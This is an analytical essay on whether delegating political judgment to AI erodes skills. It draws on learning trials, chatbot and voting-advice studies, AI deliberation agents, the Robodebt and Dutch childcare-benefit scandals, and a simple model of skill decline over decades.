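Trained professionals can lose out in the same way when the material is new to them. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software engineers were randomly assigned to do a programming task with or without access to an AI assistant. The task required them to learn something unfamiliar. On a later quiz without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which reviews the trial, the AI group did not finish the task significantly faster, and those who had delegated the work to the assistant scored lowest on the quiz. As with the hints, people chose whether to delegate, so these low scores may partly reflect the kind of people who delegate.

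Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help instead. They gave 124 people logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order using five clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points earned money. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group never had help. The other two could press a button that revealed where one object belonged, at a cost of 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

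All three groups got faster with practice. Wu and colleagues measured skill as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, this rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. The difference between no help and cheap help passes only a lenient statistical test, similar to the one in the jury study. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. The effect of access may have been small partly because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

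Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability before and after. People gained more if they spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help. Once the model accounted for this and for initial ability, how often they asked for help made no difference. If the relationship is causal, a councillor could consult an assistant often without learning less, provided she first tried to work out the answer. But the researchers did not assign anyone to think first, and people who choose to may learn faster anyway.

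They also found that performance with help was a misleading guide to performance without it. When they used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last, the prediction was too high for those who had used the assistant and slightly too low for those who had not.

The Turkish students, the engineers and the puzzle-solvers were all learning something new, so their results concern failure to acquire a skill. They apply best to a newly elected councillor writing her first budget with an assistant. Liu's participants already had the skill, but they went without practice for only about ten minutes. The trials provide very little evidence about a veteran councillor who has not drafted a budget for a decade, and the pilots and accountants remain a better comparison.

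It is also unclear how long the effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and note that the impairment might fade within hours or grow with daily use. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT did worse for longer, but those students, too, were learning new material.

### Chatbots and political knowledge

People do not yet seem to ask chatbots to govern for them. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.30 million conversations with AI systems from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 percent, using a broad definition that included court rulings, benefits and dealings with public agencies. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and much less often stated an opinion. The collections are not a representative sample of users, because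 some contain only conversations that people chose to share.

If these conversations are typical, citizens are losing practice at finding information and putting a case in writing. A resident who asks a chatbot to draft her complaint to the housing office still takes political action, but she uses much less of the skill. A trial could compare the letters people later write alone, but researchers have mostly studied what people learn from chatbots.

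*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in Britain, followed by randomised trials with 2,858 people. From the survey, it estimates that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In the trials, participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four political topics, chosen at random. Before and after their research, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements. Their knowledge of those topics improved almost equally with either tool, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes these trials.

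In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two trials in which Americans learned about crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users. They also understood the material better than Google users did.

These trials are good evidence against the simplest fear, that people who get political information from chatbots end up misinformed. But they test only whether people know more about a topic they have just researched. A resident who learns from a chatbot that crime has fallen may be no better at finding and weighing the evidence on the next question. The comparison with search also favours chatbots, because a search engine does part of the research for the user too. Reading the police force's annual report and asking a councillor about it would be harder and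 might teach more.

How people talk to the chatbot may matter too. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot about issues such as unemployment and air quality in the United States and India. They had told the chatbot to act as a tutor without giving the answers to the test questions. Participants took the same knowledge test and rated their confidence in their understanding before and after. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much participants learned because of the chatbot.

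Fuller explanations went with larger gains in knowledge only to the extent that users were mentally engaged, which the researchers judged from words expressing reasoning, doubt or insight. Confidence also rose with fuller explanations, partly because users reflected more and partly apart from any reflection that the researchers could detect. A resident might therefore feel surer of her judgment after a long explanation of the budget without knowing more. However, the researchers did not assign people to be engaged, and interested people may both write more thoughtfully and learn more. The chatbot produced about seven words for every one that a user typed.

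Deliberation is harder to study than knowledge because it takes at least two people. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), researchers gave some participants in online political arguments an assistant that suggested how to reword a message before they sent it. People could accept the suggestion, edit it or keep their own words. The conversations went better, and participants became more committed to treating opponents' views with respect. They might have learned from the suggestions how to phrase objections more tactfully, or they might have come to rely on the assistant, as the Turkish students relied on ChatGPT. To find out which, the researchers would need to observe the same people in another argument without the assistant.

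### Advice on how to vote

Voting advice applications are websites that ask people about policies and tell them which party agrees with them most. General chatbots can now do the same. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested how good the advice would be. They took survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, gave Google's Gemini each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate change, and asked it to recommend a party. They scored the match between a voter and a party as

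−(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

where x is the voter's position on an issue from 1 to 11, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is how important the issue is to the voter, from 1 to 5. Perfect agreement scores zero. If a voter at 9 on taxes thinks the issue matters a great deal (5), a party at 6 loses 15 points with her on that issue.

By this measure, a slim majority of voters would have done better to follow Gemini than to vote as they did, and just over 10 percent would have done worse. People with little education or interest in politics stood to gain most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

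Nobody in the study received the advice, so it shows nothing about anyone's skills, but it does show what people might give up. Atkinson and Saproza count it as an advantage that voters would no longer need to learn where the parties stand. Schumpeter would probably have agreed, since he thought most voters would never learn it anyway. But a voter who doesn't know where the parties stand cannot tell whether the advice suits her. Even a voter who does know would not notice the tilt towards the AfD, because she sees a single recommendation and the tilt appears only over thousands of them. Someone else has to check for it, and Atkinson and Saproza could because experts had independently assessed where the parties stood.

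Real people used the voting advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), and they liked it. Their median answer was 5 on a 7-point scale when asked whether they had gained more understanding of the political landscape. The odds of reporting a larger gain were more than twice as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used chatbots. Daily users may be better at getting useful answers, or more inclined to think well of chatbots. The study relied on participants' own reports of what they had learned, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

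### Sending an agent to deliberate

A voter who takes an AI's advice still casts her own vote. *One Person, One Bot* proposes an AI agent that would vote on every bill for her, while she would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. The paper admits a risk Tocqueville would have recognised, that people who give only their opinion, with no responsibility for the consequences, may easily become capricious.

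Such an agent has to predict what its owner wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted others better than a rule that assumed people always preferred the policies of the candidate on their own side. The study tests the agent, and it depends on citizens having weighed the policies themselves. If they stopped doing so, their agents could be trained only on old choices.

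*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents already deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of her views. It periodically looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges it can represent her. It writes an opinion in her name and ranks possible joint statements, and a voting rule picks the statement with the broadest support. The user need not know about most of the debates her agent has joined. By the time of writing, 159 agents had taken part in 140 deliberations.

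Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 out of a maximum of 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users decided when to be interviewed. But Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions written from memory reflected the language model's default view instead of the user's.

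Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email shows each user the action most likely to misrepresent her. This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires her to recognise the mistake. If she has never thought about the topic, she must form an opinion before she can judge the action, and she has missed the discussion that might have helped her form one.

In a preregistered trial, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*) compared taking part in a decision with being represented by AI. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy, a task similar to the council's. Each person went through three processes in random order. In one, they argued for their own views in a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the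 discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy.

People preferred to speak for themselves. They rated the direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, representation by an agent at 6.9 and the single system at 6.1. But they rated representation about as fair as direct discussion, and the small difference could be chance. Some commented that their agent had represented them accurately, while one complained of having "no agency in the discussion" and another found it hard to keep up with the bots. Since the direct discussion included no other people, the trial did not test whether participants would rather send an agent than talk with other people themselves, but when the researchers asked them to compare those two options, opinion split evenly.

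Before and after each process, participants also stated how they would divide the budget. They changed their allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. Deliberation should sometimes change people's minds, so the larger change may be weak evidence that participants got more out of speaking for themselves. But the difference is small, and people can change their minds for the worse.

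Agents may alter bargaining more than they alter opinions. In 5,947 simulated discussions without human participants, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. A citizen who discovered this could get more of what she wanted by changing her agent's instructions. She would learn something about directing an agent but little about what her opponents might accept in return.

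### The missing trial

Researchers have had people do general tasks with AI help and then tested them without it. They have also tested AI on political tasks, but those studies did not measure how people later performed without it.

| Study | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions and reading | Similar problems without help |
| Shen and Tamkin | Learning to program something new | A quiz without help |
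| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | A test without help |
| Wu and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Similar puzzles without help |
| Luettgau and colleagues; Taylor and Richey | Researching political issues | Knowledge of those issues |
| Furniturewala and colleagues | Discussing political issues | Knowledge and confidence |
| *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* | Arguing about politics | Quality of the assisted conversation and respect for opponents' views |
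| *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* | Choosing a party | Satisfaction and self-reported knowledge |
| Atkinson and Saproza | Choosing a party, in simulation | How well the advice matched voters' views |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Predicting policy choices | Accuracy of the agents |
| Low and colleagues | Deliberating through an agent | Similarity of the agents' opinions |
| Anthis and colleagues | Dividing a budget, directly or through an agent | Satisfaction, fairness and changes of opinion |

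No trial has had people delegate political judgment to AI for months and then tested them without it. Among the four trials that included an unassisted test, the Turkish students practised the longest, for only six hours in all. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which proposes a research programme on AI and learning in general, argues that the necessary instruments already exist. A political version might work as follows.

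Fifty towns each recruit 32 residents, some with experience on councils or committees and some with none. Everyone first takes a test alone. Then, every week for six months, they help decide how to spend a small neighbourhood fund. The money is real because Mill and Tocqueville thought people learned from decisions whose consequences they had to live with. The residents are randomly assigned to three groups. One works from documents, another gets a recommendation and a finished draft from an AI system, and the third gets a system that asks questions and offers hints but leaves the decision to them.

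The number of people follows from the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. For a trial with an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual standard of evidence, each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people, where d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, d was 0.20, which gives 400 people per group, or 1,200 for three groups. If a quarter of the residents dropped out over six months, the trial would have to start with 1,600. An effect as large as the one among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, where d was about 0.74, would need only about 30 per group. But comparing experienced residents with beginners would take more people, and so would any tendency for residents of the same town to resemble one another.

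At the end, the researchers switch off the AI systems and give everyone a second test in a supervised room, with a third a month later. The tests should cover several political skills. Residents could look for errors planted in a budget, or decide which of two forecasts to trust and what further evidence to ask for. To test bargaining, four residents could divide a sum of money, each with a private list of what each outcome is worth to them. The researchers could then score the deal without deciding whose politics were right. To test deliberation, judges who don't know a resident's group could score how well she answers an objection, perhaps with a rubric like the one in *Agora*.

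The tests before and after must be alike. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the analysis could not show that AI caused the gap. For the same reason, each of the political tests should use new cases of equal difficulty.

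Residents in the first group would also have chatbots on their phones. The researchers could ask them not to use these and record how many did, but they should still compare the groups as randomly assigned. Comparing only those who complied would repeat the problem with Liu's hints, because people who follow such an instruction for six months are unusual. If many people used chatbots anyway, the trial would probably understate the effect of delegation.

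Finally, the researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of the residents for good results on the last tests. If those who had relied on the AI system did worse only when they were not paid, they had mostly lost the motivation to try. If, even when paid, experienced residents who had used the AI system declined from their own earlier scores more than the group that worked from documents, that would point to atrophy. If beginners with the AI system improved less than beginners without it, they had failed to acquire the skill.

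## What happens inside governments that automate decisions

Nobody has run such a trial, but some governments have let software handle benefit claims for decades. When this went badly wrong in Australia and the Netherlands, inquiries questioned the officials under oath. The inquiry records concern real public decisions, unlike the trials with fractions and puzzles. But nobody introduced the software at random or tested officials beforehand, so the records show what officials knew and did, but seldom whether they had become less skilled.

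### What governments delegate now

Delegation has gone furthest in routine decisions about individuals. In 2017, the Swedish town of Trelleborg began using software to decide many applications for social assistance. American courts delegate less. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes how judges in some courts consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when they decide on sentences or parole. The judges still decide, but they cannot trace how the program arrived at a score because it is proprietary.

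Politicians have also used AI to write laws. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft an ordinance on stolen water meters, and all 36 members of the council voted for it. He revealed ChatGPT's role only after the vote. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

The United Arab Emirates has announced a much larger plan. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that in April 2026 the Cabinet set a two-year target for moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. But Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government was still developing its system for drafting laws and hoped to offer it to legislators and government lawyers the following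 year. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, said the system would link laws with court rulings and public opinion, look for gaps and propose drafts, which specialists would review. The government wants it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent.

*UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* (Nandkeolyar) reports that a white paper on the plan also gives people the final say. According to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the white paper proposes a live digital model of the country's laws that would suggest amendments and simulate their effect on the economy. If this works, Emirati lawyers will get plenty of practice at checking drafts but much less at working out what a law should address. The result would be weak evidence about citizens' political skills, because the country's national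 council only advises on laws and citizens elect only half of its members.

Albania's "AI minister" has done less than the title suggests. Diella began as a chatbot on the state's public services website, and in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in his cabinet with responsibility for public contracts. A year later, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation covered in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The investigation could not establish what Diella did in tenders. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that Rama had told critics he was not delegating final decisions. In March 2026 he set 2027 as the target for AI-based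 procurement, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).

Citizens do use Diella a lot as an assistant. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a government video in which the avatar claims more than 3 million interactions and help with over 160,000 official documents since January 2025. Citizens can now say what they need in ordinary language without finding the right form. They lose some practice at dealing with the bureaucracy, though few people would call filling in forms a political skill.

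Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that the government's next step is a central purchasing system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Rama has also announced a second AI system for procurement, Gjoni, and promises that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That safeguard will work only if enough people outside the government still know how a tender should run.

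Most delegation in ministries consists of officials asking an AI assistant to summarise a report or draft an email, so it gets less attention. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Neither exercise tested how well anyone could write a briefing without Copilot. Senior politicians use such tools too. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

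### Whether the public would let AI decide

In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 percent of Europeans supported giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of British respondents were opposed. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, and some respondents may have been expressing a low opinion of their politicians. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten Americans said AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country.

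People seem more comfortable when politicians stay involved. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 Germans to judge different ways of setting the European Union's budget. Respondents considered a decision by an algorithm alone the least legitimate. When politicians decided with an algorithm's help, respondents thought the process and its results were about as legitimate as under the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, but they considered the existing arrangement more democratic.

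The public may therefore resist an AI government but accept a council that approves an AI's drafts, and if the councillors stop reading those drafts, residents may never find out.

### From judging cases to running a system

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described in 2002 how computers had changed the work of large government agencies. Their main examples were student grants and traffic fines. They distinguished three kinds of office:

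| Kind of office | Who settles a case | Skills that people practise there |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who considers the applicant's circumstances | Interviewing, weighing unusual cases, giving reasons |
| Screen-level | An official whose software sets the questions and works out much of the answer | Collecting accurate information, noticing when a case doesn't fit the form |
| System-level | Software, with no official involved | Turning law into code, explaining decisions by telephone, handling objections |

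Issuing speeding fines is an example of system-level work. A camera photographs the car, a computer finds the owner, and the fine goes out in the post. The remaining staff maintain the system, manage the process or answer questions from the public.

Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in this, since an applicant no longer depends on which official opens her file. But they pointed out that officials' discretion passes to the people who design the system. For instance, a programmer has to decide what counts as living with one's parents, and her choice then applies to every student in the country. They worried that neither parliament nor the courts were well placed to check such choices.

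They were writing about legal power, so the skills in the table are inferred from their account. If the inference is right, a system-level agency gets better at designing rules and worse at judging people's circumstances. Only the staff who handle objections still have to judge individual cases. In a street-level office, they could have learned to do this from years of ordinary claims. Nobody in a system-level office handles ordinary claims, so after a generation objections staff may never learn the skill.

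The account fits agencies that apply detailed rules to very large numbers of people, but it fits council budgeting poorly because no statute determines how much a town should spend on parks. Even in welfare agencies, the loss of case skills doesn't explain every failure.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with their fortnightly reports.

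Suppose a student earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Dividing 26,000 dollars by the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars in each, so the department concludes that she lied and owes it money.

Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually investigated mismatches first, for example by asking the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and by late 2016 the department was sending about that many letters a week. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people.

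In 2023, the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its evidence leaves little doubt that officials could recognise the error. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not a lawful way to establish such debts. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain what was going wrong, but the scheme continued.

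At first, outsiders with the necessary skill made no more difference. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the department did not appeal and continued to average other people's incomes. In 2018 a law firm gave the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

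Taylor and the lawyers therefore had the skill to notice the error but no authority to stop the scheme, and their superiors, who had that authority, chose not to use it. A course in calculating benefits would not have helped either group. The commission gathered less evidence about how the scheme affected skills over time. Staff who joined in 2017 may have learned averaging as the normal way to calculate a debt, which would be mis-skilling, but nobody tested them.

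### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay all the childcare benefit they had received. Some lost their homes or fell into debts that lasted for years. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Software mainly helped to choose whom to investigate. From 2013 the authority used a model that gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model used Dutch nationality as a factor, and the Dutch data protection authority later judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International found that the officials who examined these applications received no explanation for the high scores. Because investigators saw one file at a time, even an excellent one would have had trouble noticing that the model was singling out foreigners.

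People were responsible for the harshest part. The authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her own share of the childcare costs was entitled to nothing. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could therefore lead to a bill for ten thousand. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019, although its judges had the skill and authority to decide otherwise. The court later acknowledged that it had taken too long to change course.

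*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020, criticised the cabinet, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. A second inquiry's 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, also traced the harm to anti-fraud policies that parliament had supported.

As in Australia, an official had seen the problem. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of about 300 parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Lost skill explains little of this. The officials who checked applications lacked information about the model, Palmen had no authority, and her superiors were unwilling to admit a mistake.

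### When officials follow the machine

The Dutch scandal raises the question of whether officials trust an algorithm too much or only when it confirms their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both possibilities in three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

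In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found the same result in a second experiment, with 904 people, in which they also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher appeared to belong to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

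The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or guessed what the researchers were looking for.

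The null results are good evidence against the idea that people defer to a computer simply because it is a computer. They are weaker evidence about daily work, because participants made a single judgment about imaginary teachers, and complacency sets in only after a machine has been right for a while. An official who has accepted 2,000 correct scores may check the next one much less carefully than a participant would.

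A recent case in England looks more like selective adherence. In October 2025 West Midlands Police supported banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The force's evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that the false reference had come from Microsoft's Copilot, and he retired within days.

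The officers almost certainly had the skill to check whether two well-known clubs had played each other, which takes about a minute. The chief inspector of constabulary, who reviewed the case, found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and blamed confirmation bias, because the force had looked for material to support a ban it already favoured. An officer who wanted the fans to come would have had good reason to check the match.

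### Junior posts and consultants

In each case, somebody knew enough to catch the error. Vladimír Šucha, a former head of the European Commission's research service, worries that future ministries will have no such person. In a June 2026 essay for Social Europe, he argues that an institution consists largely of accumulated judgment. Officials know which argument will persuade a particular minister, or which budget line hides a problem. They learn this from colleagues over many years and could not write much of it down.

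Šucha expects the loss to happen in stages. An AI assistant saves time, as in the British trial, and managers realise they could produce the same output with fewer people. They cut the junior posts first, because AI can most easily match that work. But juniors were learning the judgment they would later need as senior officials. The ministry's output stays the same, so nobody notices the loss until the system makes a serious error and too few people are left who can recognise it. Bainbridge described the same problem among plant operators.

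Šucha thinks institutions are more at risk than individuals. Someone who relies too much on a tool may sense that she is getting worse and stop, whereas a manager who replaces staff saves money immediately and will probably have moved on before the harm appears. He would let AI screen research papers, or make forecasts that officials can check against events each day. He would not let it draft the options in a minister's briefing, because the wording affects what the minister considers possible and no later result would show that an option was missing.

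Šucha has no measurements of this process, and he points out that almost no institution records what its staff can do unaided. The nearest evidence comes from governments that handed work to management consultants. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mazzucato and Collington argue that governments that outsource their thinking stop learning and then need more consultants. Lord Agnew, a British minister, wrote in 2020 that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by keeping its brightest people away from the hardest problems.

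Research on English hospitals supports part of this. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2019) followed 120 hospital trusts over four years and found that those spending more on consultants tended to become less efficient. A later paper by the same group found that using consultants tended to lead to more use of them, as one would expect if outsourcing weakened a hospital's own abilities. But consultants are also good at selling further work, and a struggling hospital may keep hiring them for reasons unrelated to lost skill. The researchers measured spending and efficiency but did not test managers' skills.

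Robodebt shows that a government can pay for advice and not use it. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, paid the consultancy PwC nearly a million dollars for work on it, and PwC never delivered the final report. But the case is a poor example of dependence on consultants, because the Department of Social Services' own lawyers had already identified the central problem.

The comparison with consultants is also imperfect because governments often hire them for unusual projects and leave the routine work to staff, while AI tends to take over routine work first. A young official in a ministry full of consultants may never design a reform, but she still learns how to read a budget. Šucha's ministry would not employ her. On the other hand, consultants take what they learn to their next client, and a government can hire them as officials if it needs to. That would be harder if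 consultancies had also replaced their juniors with AI.

Šucha is right that lost judgment cannot be recovered on demand in the short term, but governments have regained abilities they had outsourced. Hefetz and Warner (2004) found that American local governments in the 1990s often took services back from contractors, partly because the contractors were hard to monitor. A town that resumes collecting its own rubbish can hire experienced drivers, but it would find it harder to hire someone who knows why the last three attempts to close a library failed.

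His argument is therefore plausible as an explanation of why people fail to acquire skills. The evidence from consultants gives it some support, but the public failures so far do not. Robodebt might have gone ahead even if the department had employed twice as many experienced officers, because the people in charge were ignoring the ones it had.

### Who exposed the failures

People outside the agencies eventually stopped both schemes. In Australia, Victoria Legal Aid helped Deanna Amato challenge her Robodebt demand in court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez fought for the parents for years. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what the tax authority had tried to keep quiet, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers questions they did not want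 to answer.

Something similar happened in Florida, where police repeatedly visited residents whom a program had flagged as likely to commit crimes. A former officer told the *Tampa Bay Times* that the policy was to make these people's lives miserable until they moved or sued. The Stimson Center reports that their lawsuit ended the scheme.

Some of these people learned politics from their experience of automation, though Tocqueville might have predicted that it would make them passive. Australian volunteers started #NotMyDebt, a campaign that collected people's stories online and explained how to dispute a debt. Dutch parents who had never been politically active gave interviews, lobbied parliament and joined a panel that advised the government on compensation. Like the residents of Flint under their emergency manager, they had a serious grievance and somebody to blame.

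These people took nearly three years to succeed, from Carney's first ruling to the government's concession in the Amato case, and many others suffered in the meantime. They also relied on expertise that had developed before the software arrived. Carney had reviewed welfare decisions for decades, and the journalists and lawyers knew how to read a government file. If AI took over junior work in law firms and newspapers as well as in ministries, their successors might never get that training.

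The evidence is also biased, because inquiries investigate only the failures that come to light. In Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, governments sent demands to identifiable people, who knew they did not owe the money. If an automated budget spent slightly too little on flood defences every year, nobody would receive a demand to challenge in court, and residents might not discover the error until there was a flood.

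## Models of how skill could decline over decades

The decline that Šucha fears would take decades, so some researchers have modeled it with equations. Their models can show what would follow from certain assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but not whether the assumptions are true. The results depend heavily on the assumption about how people relearn a skill once most of them have lost it.

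### Practising less

Let S be the average political skill of the imaginary council, from 0 (nobody can do the work) to 1 (everybody does it perfectly), and let p be the share of decisions that councillors still make themselves. A simple equation with both learning and forgetting is

dS/dt = λp(1 − S) − δS

The left side is the change in skill per year. The first term on the right is learning, which depends on how many decisions the councillors make and how much they still have to learn. The second is forgetting, which removes a fixed fraction δ of their skill each year. Skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

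S = λp / (λp + δ)

Suppose λ, the speed of learning, is 0.3 a year and δ is 0.1. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for a political skill. A council that makes all its own decisions settles at a skill level of 0.75. If it makes half of them, it settles at 0.60, and if it makes a tenth, it settles at 0.23.

Delegating the first half of the decisions lowers skill by 0.15, and delegating the other half lowers it by another 0.60, because practice has diminishing returns. A councillor who makes a hundred decisions a year learns little from the last few, because she already knows most of what they could teach her. If she made only ten a year, she would still have nearly everything to learn, and losing five of them would reduce her skill much more. If politics works like this, a town could automate half its decisions, find its councillors almost as able as before,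 and wrongly conclude that it could safely automate the rest.

The decline is also slow. If the council suddenly hands over nine-tenths of its decisions, its skill is still 0.54 after four years and 0.37 after ten. Recovery is quicker because the councillors are practising again. Five years of making every decision would take them from 0.23 to 0.68. But the imaginary council had only four months to write its budget, and that much practice would raise its skill from 0.37 to about 0.42.

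### When the machine overtakes the council

The equation does not explain why the council delegates. A plausible reason is that the machine makes better decisions. Let A be the quality of the machine's decisions, on the same scale as S. As a crude rule, suppose the councillors make only a tenth of the decisions themselves when A is higher than S, and all of them otherwise.

With S at 0.75 and A at 0.5, the councillors do the work themselves, and they still do so when the supplier improves the machine to 0.74. At 0.76, they delegate the work and their skill begins to fall. This widens the gap between them and the machine, which gives them more reason to delegate. Their skill ends up at 0.23, so they lose more than two-thirds of it after a 0.02 improvement in the machine.

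If the machine then gets worse and A drops back to 0.5, the original councillors would have beaten it easily, but the present ones can't, so they go on delegating. The town now gets decisions of quality 0.5 where it once got 0.75, although at every point the councillors chose whichever was better. They would take the work back only if A fell below 0.23. When A is between 0.23 and 0.75, a town could have either a skilled council that ignores the machine or an unskilled one that depends on it. Which one it has depends on its history, a property called hysteresis.

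The council's skill takes about five years to fall from 0.75 to 0.5, so if the machine deteriorated sooner than that, the councillors would notice that they were still better and take over. The loss of skill is always reversible in this model, because even later the councillors could switch the machine off and become better than it again in just under two years. Reversing the loss would be hard, though, because they would govern worse than the machine in the meantime, and voters might not forgive them.

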